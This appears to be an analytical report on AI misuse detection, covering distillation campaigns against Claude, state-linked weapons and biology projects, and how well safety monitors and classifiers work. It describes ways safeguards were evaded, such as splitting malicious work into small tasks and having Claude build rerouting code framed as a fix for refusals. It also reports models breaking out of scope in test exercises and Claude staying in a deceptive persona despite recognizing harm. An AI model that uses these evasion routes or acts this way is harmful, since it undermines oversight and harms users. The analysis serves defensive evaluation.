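Blocking misuse of one model can also push it to other models and companies. Zhipu, which sells its models abroad under the name Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

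### Earlier links and identity checks

Anthropic might have found part of Alibaba's second pool of accounts before Alibaba's peak by tracing connections from Xiaomi's traffic. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Xiaomi's campaign took place in March and April. This inference assumes that the shared accounts were already active then. Anthropic hasn't said when they opened or when it discovered Xiaomi's campaign.

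Identity checks would make each replacement account harder to get. Anthropic can now require users to prove who they are when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. By the February disclosure, it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters were exploiting most.

A check at registration would probably have stopped many accounts with invented names or stolen cards. It would do nothing about keys stolen from legitimate companies, which resellers also use, or about transcripts that somebody buys afterward. Fraudsters can also obtain false or borrowed documents. How much that helps them depends on how long each account survives. If a usable identity costs c dollars, and an account makes r exchanges a day for L days, the identity adds

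c / (r × L)

to the cost of each exchange. With a $20 identity and 860 exchanges a day, an account that lasts ten days adds about a quarter of a cent. If Anthropic bans it within two hours, the added cost is about 28 cents, which at 3 million exchanges a day would be a serious expense even for Alibaba. Identity checks and fast linking are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

Identity checks would drive away some honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and 2% of honest customers would rather leave than show identification. Checking everyone would drive away about 200,000 people. If the service checked only accounts flagged by a monitor, and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest ones, about 10,000 honest customers would face a check and 200 would leave. The second policy is far better for honest customers, but it misses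 any fraudulent account that the monitor doesn't flag.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful for training. This could be worse for an innocent customer than an identity check, because they may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers. A customer who has to show a passport at least knows there is a problem and can fix it.

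### Why the campaigns grew so large

Anthropic had described the method in February, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House warning in April, before Alibaba's peak, so lack of awareness doesn't explain the summer's figures. The more likely reasons are that the requests looked legitimate, the accounts were easy to replace, and the companies spread their work over several providers and cloud platforms. The agencies want providers to compare activity across companies, which should help but would mean sharing more information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

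Anthropic's approach to enforcement may also have delayed its response. It tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole operation, instead of banning accounts one by one. That makes sense when single bans achieve so little, but at Alibaba's peak each extra day of investigation gave the copiers up to 3 million more exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and watched the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic hasn't said how long it took to cut MiniMax off.

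Copiers may not need much time. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If that includes the smallest September campaign, which collected 400,000 exchanges, then that number would be more than enough. Alibaba at its peak collected that many in a little over three hours. A monitor that finds the network after a week could still limit how much the copiers learn, but they would already have useful training data.

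Anthropic says it strengthened its distillation classifiers when it launched Fable 5 and now blocks requests it is confident belong to a campaign. It has published no recall or false positive rate for these classifiers. The US agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model, which came out in July. If they are right, the stronger classifiers still let through a lot of distillation requests.

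## Weapons, biology and fraud projects made of ordinary-looking requests

The distillation campaigns were hard to detect because each request resembled ordinary work. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes other projects that were hard to detect for the same reason, including a scheme to get around trade controls, a network of deceptive dating apps and software for weapons. Someone who looked at the whole account, or at the product it served, could generally work out the purpose of those projects. In five biology cases in the report, however, even a person who had read every message might not have known what the research was for.

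### Buying parts and running dating apps

A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request price quotes and write tender documents. The goods included magnetometers, solar-cell wafers and oxygen systems for aircrews, all of which have civilian and military uses. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. It considers such activity particularly hard to identify because each request seems ordinary.

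But the user's briefings for the director, which Claude helped write, openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A classifier that read just one of them would have had a good chance of flagging it. The emails to suppliers hid the real customer, so a monitor that read only those would have found an unnamed research organisation asking for prices. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones, but it hasn't said which request or account signal led it to the user.

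The dating apps are a better example of deception that no single exchange reveals. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps, which it advertised as having only human users, but Claude played most of the people on them. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented characters. At least 25,000 real people took part in the conversations, an average of up to about 94 messages per person. The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

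Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They barred the characters from admitting to being automated, but a companion app might do the same with users who know they are talking to an AI. Nothing in a chat showed that these users didn't know, or that the apps charged them to keep the conversation going. The number of messages wouldn't have distinguished these apps either, since a popular companion app could send just as many.

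In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that read the reasoning might have flagged those exchanges, and one flag could have been enough for an investigator to look up the app and learn how the studio advertised it. Anthropic hasn't said how it found the network, but says its general detection of account abuse often disrupts accounts like these, because most of them came from resellers' proxy networks.

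### Weapons software split across sessions

The report also covers four groups that used Claude to write software for conventional weapons. They divided the work among many sessions to conceal its purpose. One group, in northern Yemen, was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

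A monitor that combined the group's sessions would have linked flight-control code, simulations and later questions about a failed launch. Together, these are much harder to mistake for a hobby project than any one of them alone. Even a good monitor would have had to act early, because by the time of the ban the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Splitting up the work also helped an Iranian user who was building spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into small web-development tasks. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the small tasks, so it's unclear how much the tactic helped.

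Linking accounts also has limits, because the linked accounts may contain no further evidence of misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work unrelated to weapons.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. It did not name their institutions or countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them. In all five cases, the users got around the company's ban on access from certain regions.

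| Case | What the classifier did | What account or institutional evidence showed | What led to the discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | Work planned at a military institute, and a covert platform serving dozens of researchers | The classifier's block, then a wider investigation | Bans and removal of the relay networks, but the operator returned within days |
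| Avian influenza | Confined the work to weaker models, according to Anthropic | Access through rented US servers and an auto-generated email name | Not published | Ban |
| Orthopoxviruses | Did not block the grant application | A state-associated laboratory, and a reseller sharing proxies with accounts already banned | Not published | Ban |
| Venoms | Largely left the work alone, by design | A state-supported research program | Not published | Ban in May 2026 for evading regional limits |
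| Toxins | Largely left the work alone, by design | A national research program | Not published | Ban in May 2026 for evading regional limits |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026 with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more harmful. Scientists sometimes do such work to develop vaccines and treatments. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, and Anthropic investigated further because the research was due to take place at a military institute.

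The investigation uncovered a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide what they wrote. The blocked request would normally have gone through this platform, so Anthropic may have been lucky to see it so clearly. The platform's developers used Claude through accounts outside that service, which presumably left the investigators more to read.

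The operator returned within days of the ban. The developer changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would refuse still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The request was believable because many honest developers want a backup for when a model refuses. Claude also helped edit later material from the chikungunya project that made the changes to the virus sound less worrying.

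In the avian influenza case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic credits the researcher's use of weaker models to its classifiers, which block this kind of work on stronger ones, and judges that Claude's help was mostly clerical. But it doesn't say that the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked, so price or habit may explain part of the choice. Either way, lighter safeguards on weak models are tolerable only while those models are too weak to help much.

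The orthopoxvirus case is more troubling in this respect because it involved Opus 5, a much stronger model. One of the reseller's customers used it to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier didn't block the work, which was explicitly about weakening a virus. Opus 5 also takes over when Claude Fable 5's classifier stops a biology question. The user then gets less capable help, but may still get a good deal of it.

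The venom and toxin researchers described largely medical aims, such as new painkillers. The classifier did not intervene because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so counting these cases as its mistakes would be unfair. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in progress reports. A monitor could look for such requests, though scientists also have innocent reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

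Anthropic has published what prompted its investigation in only one of the five cases, and that was a classifier's block. Content monitoring can therefore provide a useful lead even when the person it blocks goes elsewhere. Four of the cases date from May 2026, so one investigation may have led to another.

### Why reading everything may not be enough

Biological knowledge is often dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve a beneficial or harmful purpose. The user's instructions can often show whether a coding agent's action was authorized, but a biologist's messages may not reveal the purpose of the work. Someone working on a weapon can call it vaccine research and ask the same questions a real vaccine researcher would.

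Scientists on a weapons project may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a monitor that perfectly detected dishonesty would have cleared them.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged this uncertainty in the chikungunya case. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes him as saying, "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, went further, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber may be right, but the published evidence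 doesn't establish it.

When a classifier can't determine a request's purpose, the developer has to decide which mistakes to accept. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate many legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that rerouting these questions quickly provoked a backlash from AI researchers.

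In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Better rules can therefore distinguish patients from virologists, but they don't help much in identifying which virologists intend harm. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report what share it catches.

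### A search by institution

Anthropic has also searched by institution, looking at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

If "most" means at least 18 of the 35, then at most 17 had that potential, a precision of no more than

17 / 35 ≈ 49%

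for finding dual-use research. The precision for finding weapons research is unknown and could be zero. As a way of choosing what experts should read, this is still very useful, because a small team can examine 35 projects properly. The search also shows that researchers at these institutions are using Claude despite the regional restrictions, and what they are using it for.

Anthropic's findings can't show whether those institutions do more dual-use research than others, because Anthropic began with institutions it already distrusted and published no comparison group. A search of American or European universities might find a similar share, since people who develop vaccines and drugs do this kind of work everywhere. Anthropic could test this by having biosecurity experts review requests from both groups without knowing which institutions they came from. If the experts rated both groups alike,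 the case for concern would rest on the researchers' employers rather than their requests.

Where someone works can be a sensible reason for concern, because several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, according to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites. But an affiliation may be misleading. The chikungunya application gave the impression that civilians were pursuing the research, although the researchers planned to do it at a military institute.

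The search also works only if Anthropic can identify a person's employer. A grant application usually names the institution, but a question about data analysis may not. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case mixed more than a dozen unrelated customers in one account. Researchers who never mentioned an employer, or whose records the provider never kept, would probably not be among the 35 projects.

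### Vetting the researchers

Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the benefits of dual-use biology while preventing the harm. It now believes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programs, in which a company checks who the researchers are before loosening safeguards for them.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one such program, which gives vetted life scientists access to the company's most capable biology model. Anthropic keeps their prompts and replies for 30 days by default to monitor them. For organisations with zero data retention, it is also preparing a system that monitors records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

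OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for more information about themselves and their proposed uses. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before allowing more detailed answers on dual-use topics. It still blocks help with weapons and watches for abuse, which is wise because an approved researcher's plans could change.

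The five users were in regions Anthropic doesn't serve, so they would presumably have failed its checks if they had applied under their real identities. But they got access to Claude despite that restriction, so a trusted-user program helps only if its checks are much harder to fool than ordinary registration. The checks probably would be harder to fool, since an impostor would need a convincing institution and research record as well as an email address and a payment card. Even then, the program wouldn't prevent misuse of a model like Opus 5 if anyone with an ordinary account could still use it for the same work.

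Vetting is also weaker against people with real credentials. The avian influenza researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. A similar researcher in a supported country might well have passed vetting.

The restrictions also hinder legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explained in August 2026 that biologists and chemists would remain limited to Opus-class models for now, and that the access program for its stronger models had only just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic has since opened applications more widely, but still reserves its most capable model for vetted organisations. OpenAI similarly restricts its specialized model. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic route for laboratories at US universities, which would exclude a university laboratory in Kenya, for example. A large drug company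 can assign someone to the paperwork, but a small laboratory or an independent researcher may find it much harder to qualify.

Summarised Essays' *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026) recounts a broader objection that an anonymous biologist made in June 2026. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so Anthropic has to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit before restricting it. The September report partly meets this demand by documenting state-linked researchers' covert use of Claude for work that could be dangerous. However, it doesn't show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon, and Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

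The case for vetting depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose 10,000 biologists want a restricted capability and 10 of them would misuse it. Blocking everyone stops all 10 but also denies the capability to 9,990 honest researchers. If vetting rejects 9 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest researchers, about 500 honest researchers lose access, far fewer than under a complete block. Compared with open access, vetting would be justified only if those 9 people could do very serious harm, and the remaining one would still have the full capability.

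If a model could help cause a pandemic, the possible harm is severe enough to make vetting reasonable even without proof that anyone has tried. The case for vetting is weaker for work like the venom and toxin projects, because those substances don't spread from person to person and the same tools may lead to new painkillers. Restricting those tools would require many ordinary drug researchers to apply for access.

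Refused questions can go to a competitor, as they did on the chikungunya platform, so vetting at one company would mostly affect the work that only its models could do. Anthropic's capability assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help unavailable anywhere else. That is a good reason to restrict it now, but it will become a weaker one as less restricted models catch up.

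## What a flag in hindsight proves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both run monitors on the records of their own failures and reported that some of the monitors would have flagged them. A flag on an old record is far from proof that the monitor would have prevented the harm, partly because developers often knew about the failure when they built the monitor.

### Monitors tested on their own training cases

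Leakage happens when information about the test cases gets into the monitor before the test. If developers study a break-in and then train a classifier to recognise it, the classifier almost always will. Anthropic's blocking monitors for escape attempts have this problem because Anthropic built them after the break-ins. Nobody had built auto mode for those incidents, so its results, though imperfect, are better evidence of how it would handle the next one.

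The Miami Herald reported a similar case from June 2026. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training, that worked on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, and a US government centre tested the new safeguards before the government lifted its export controls on the model. The independent test makes the figure more trustworthy, but the figure applies only to one known technique. The classifier also increased the number of routine coding requests that are wrongly flagged.

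Safety classifiers can score much lower on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on published prompts and 33.8% on new ones. The published prompts may have been in its training data, but they were also more openly harmful than the new ones, so prior exposure probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

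The remedy is to freeze the monitor and test it only on incidents that come later. Antivirus testers have long done this. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing lab, lists such tests going back to May 2009 on its page *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the lab froze each product as it stood on 3 March 2015 and exposed it to 1,463 pieces of malware that first appeared shortly afterward. It had tested many of the same products on 131,189 pieces of malware already in circulation for its *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015).

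| Product | Known malware detected | New malware stopped by the frozen product | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.7% | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 98.6% | 86% | 1 |
| Avast | 99.4% | 67% | 77 |
| Lavasoft | 99.7% | 53% | 19 |
| Fortinet | 99.6% | 51% | 6 |
| ThreatTrack | 98.9% | 47% | 50 |

The best and worst of these products differ by about one percentage point on known malware but by 52 points on new malware, and their scores on known malware did not predict their ranking on new malware. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the frozen products also had to work without their makers' online services, which probably lowered some scores.

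Piet, Chow and colleagues ran a comparable test on AI monitors in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Most of the antivirus products declined much more, but the team assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. State hackers and commercial copiers would certainly try to. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts kept the miss rate very low, although this works only when new jailbreaks resemble old ones.

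The harmless cases need to come from the same period as the harmful ones. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, warns that a classifier may otherwise learn to tell old files from new ones instead of good from bad. An AI company could make this mistake by comparing break-ins from July with ordinary sessions from March, when its agents used an older model and different tools.

A frozen monitor should also be tested on incidents of a different kind. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. None ranked the new sessions better than chance, even though one of these types of detector was nearly perfect when trained and tested within the second collection. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves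 the user's request, was trained on neither collection and did well on the second. This suggests that general monitors may hold up better than narrow ones, though it is only one comparison.

An AI company could copy the antivirus method fairly easily. It would freeze a monitor on a given date, run it on every incident discovered afterward, and publish the misses as well as the catches. Anthropic could start with the January break-in and the AISI incident, which its replay left out, although its staff now know both cases well.

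A monitor for known cases can still be useful, because offenders often repeat themselves. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports about child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from software that matches uploads against images already known to be abusive, and only 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones.

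### Three detections out of three

Anthropic's cyber classifiers flagged all three of the break-ins it replayed. That is a recall of 100%, but on a tiny sample. To see how low the true recall could be, let r be the chance that the classifiers catch any one incident of this kind. If the incidents are independent, the chance of catching all three is r³. An exact 95% interval excludes values of r that would make the result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is where

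r³ = 0.025, which gives r = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

The true recall could therefore be anywhere from about 29% to 100%. Auto mode caught two of the three, and the same method puts its recall between roughly 9% and 99%, a range so wide that it provides almost no information. A monitor would need about 35 catches in a row to raise the lower end to 90%.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the three incidents weren't independent. They all happened at one company, in exercises that the same partner had built, after the same kind of mistake with the internet connection. If they were so alike that they amounted to a single case, the lower end would fall to 2.5%. Counting actions instead of incidents doesn't help. The transcripts contain thousands of actions, but a monitor that recognizes the problem in one transcript will tend to flag many actions in it, and those flags are weak evidence that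 it would catch a fourth incident.

Pooling cases across companies would help much more. If a frozen monitor caught 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the interval would run from about 71% to 99%. But the companies would have to let someone run the monitor on their transcripts, and getting that permission may be harder than running the test.

### False alarms among millions of users

A retrospective test on known failures also says nothing about false alarms. Imagine a service with 100 million users, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag

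100 × 0.9 = 90 dangerous users

99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 harmless users

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, but the monitor would look very effective in hindsight because it would have caught nine out of ten known attackers.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how good a flag has to be when the thing it predicts is rare. The paper is about tools that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial, but the formula applies to any monitor. Let π be the share of users who are dangerous and LR the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. Then

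precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) / LR)

For at least half of the flags to be right, LR has to be at least (1 − π) / π. If 1% of users were dangerous, a ratio of 99 would be enough. In the example, one user in a million is dangerous, so the ratio has to be about a million, but the monitor's is 900. Fixing this requires better information about the users. Rescaling the scores into accurate probabilities doesn't help, because it leaves the users in the same order.

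A second check can supply some of it. If another monitor with the same error rates examined only the flagged users, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave 81 dangerous users and about 100 harmless ones, few enough for human reviewers to handle easily. But two monitors reading the same conversation will often make the same mistake, so a useful second check would use other evidence, such as account signals.

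Published tests tend to obscure the problem because they contain far too many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in evaluations they audited. One of their own detectors scored a respectable 0.879 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking. But when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. On a test set that was half attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%.

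Precision also depends on what share of the harmless sessions look suspicious. When the team varied only that share, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A false positive rate measured on ordinary office work may therefore be far lower than the rate at a company whose customers include security testers.

Appeals against bans are one of the few public sources of evidence about mistakes on a live service. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. The table also includes Anthropic's later figures and earlier ones from *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

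| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 3.3% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not a false positive rate. Calculating a false positive rate would take the total number of harmless users, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The 1,700 reversals are 0.12% of the 1.45 million bans, but that leaves out any mistaken bans among the roughly 96% of banned users who never appealed. Some of them knew they were guilty, and others may have decided an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. If they were wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, there would be about 47,000 mistaken bans in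 that half-year instead of 1,700.

Appeal reviewers can also wrongly uphold or overturn a ban, and a false flag that only blocks a reply never leads to an appeal. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump to 10.6% in 2026. It may have made more mistakes as it banned almost eight times as many accounts, or reviewers may have become more willing to grant appeals.

### What happens after the flag

If the 100,000 flags in the example arrived in one month and each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Twenty reviewers working in random order would get through about 19% of the flags, including those for about 17 of the 90 dangerous users the classifier flagged. The service would then catch about 17% of dangerous users in time, even though its classifier had a recall of 90%. Sorting the flags by severity would help only if the dangerous users scored higher than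 the others.

The flag must also come early enough. Pramod and colleagues found that when an attacker had split a job into innocent-looking parts, monitors judging the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the harm window in only 33–50% of the harmful records.

These losses multiply. If a monitor flags 90% of cases, half of those flags come in time, staff act on 80% of the timely ones, and the action works in 60% of those, the share of harm prevented is

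0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

A typical claim that a monitor "would have caught" a failure would include only the 0.9. The other numbers are invented for illustration, because no AI company has published the whole chain of figures for a real service.

AV-Comparatives sensibly gives a product half credit when the product leaves the decision to the user. Emsisoft's product stopped 777 of the 1,463 new threats by itself and asked the user about another 667, so the lab gave it 76% instead of 99%. The lab gives no credit for a warning that leaves part of the malware running. Half credit would be generous for the approval prompts of coding agents, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

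Whether a monitor's intervention works depends on what the user or agent does next, which a replay of a fixed transcript can't show. The share of actions denied in a replay is therefore only an indirect measure of how much harm the monitor would have stopped.

A persistent agent makes this more serious. Against a monitor that blocks 90% of attempts, an agent that tries ten independent variations has a

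1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower. Anthropic saw Mythos 5 make only fairly simple changes after a block and expects that auto mode would broadly have stopped it, but concedes that it didn't test enough to know how often the model would get through.

Resampling is better because the model can react to the block, but its results depend a lot on how long the rerun lasts. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. If the effect of a block fades in the same way, a rerun of one or two turns would make the block look more effective than it is.

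Reruns could also make models behave worse than they would have in reality if the simulated outside world looks fake. In Anthropic's full simulations of such exercises, models that did severe harm had always first described some part of the situation as fake.

We can't rerun an incident to see how people would have responded to a different intervention. Nobody can find out what the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have done after a police referral in June 2025, or what Alibaba would have done if Anthropic had banned both pools of accounts on the same day. The closest substitute is probably an experiment on milder violations. A company could randomly give some rule-breakers a warning and others a temporary suspension, then count how many return under a new account. It couldn't ethically do this with people who seem about to kill someone, and they may respond differently from spammers.

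### Judging a case when the outcome is known

People who investigate a failure know how it ended, which changes how they read the evidence. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this effect.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons, which covered several events, students who had been given an outcome rated it more probable than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students given no outcome put the chance of a British victory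 at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. An investigator reading a killer's old conversations could easily do the same, and see a plan in a violent story that once looked like fiction. Fischhoff found that the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, so it may be especially strong when people judge rare attacks.

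The second experiment is the most relevant to AI companies. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who hadn't been told the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome overestimated by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so asking people to disregard what they know seems to have very little effect.

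FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original work and two failures. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderately large effect. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the original numbers shouldn't be treated as precise.

If instructions don't work, the reviewers mustn't know the outcome, so the review should be blind. OpenAI could use a blind review to test its new referral rules. It would end the attacker's record at the day of the original decision and mix it with, say, 49 accounts that had triggered the same monitor and led to no known harm.

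The result would depend on the other 49 accounts as much as on the attacker's. If 80% of reviewers referred the attacker, but they also referred 20 of the others on average, the likelihood ratio would be

0.8 / (20 / 49) ≈ 2

and the referral would mean very little. If they referred only one of the others, the ratio would be about 39, which is impressive for human judgment. OpenAI's claim that its new rules would have led to a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case would be much more convincing with a figure like this behind it.

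Blind review is difficult in practice. Staff at an AI company will probably recognise a famous case even without names, so the company may need outside reviewers, who would then see private conversations. Whoever chooses the monitor or the new rule will usually know the outcome too, so they should make that choice before they select the cases. A language model used as a reviewer may have been trained on news reports about the attack, in which case the tester would need a model whose training data ends before the first reports.

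## Misuse that no one found

Freezing the monitor and blinding the reviewers makes a retrospective test much fairer, but it still includes only cases that somebody discovered. A case usually enters the record because a monitor flagged it, a victim complained or a company chose to publish it. As a result, a monitor's recall on known cases is usually higher than its recall on all cases. Statisticians call this selection bias, or survivorship bias when the sample contains only what passed a filter.

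The effect can be large. Suppose a monitor catches a share r of all harmful cases, and outsiders report a share v of the ones it misses. Its recall on the known cases is then

r / (r + (1 − r) × v)

If a monitor catches 30% of all cases and outsiders report 5% of the rest, its recall among known cases is about 90%. This figure rises as outsiders report fewer cases, and reaches 100% if they report none.

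A new monitor that wasn't used to compile the record doesn't automatically get this advantage, but it would still look better than it is if it relied on the same warning signs as the old one.

### How cases become public

Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. That selection suits a report meant to help other developers recognise new methods, but as test cases they could understate how well monitoring works, since novel operations may be harder to catch than everyday misuse, or overstate it, since Anthropic found every one of them. Its study of 832 banned hacking accounts similarly leaves out every hacker it failed to ban.

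People outside the companies rely heavily on public incident databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions a case must meet to enter one. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the case and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases met each condition, only 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, would end up in the database.

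The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on submissions. At the time of the study it had received 5,866, and 123 named people had sent 84% of them, mostly after reading about an incident in the news. The OECD's monitor takes articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them. It groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so it can record a case that stays in the news as several incidents.

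Combining databases is of limited help because they draw on much of the same coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used three databases to collect 1,331 incidents involving children, and 1,143 of them came from the OECD's database.

Mengesha and colleagues also give an idea of how much the databases miss. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place, but found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025, only six of which concerned individual people. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. A poor reply also doesn't mean the user came to harm. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would contain very few of these conversations.

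Trends in the database can mislead too. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Each conversation had probably become safer, although someone counting entries would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

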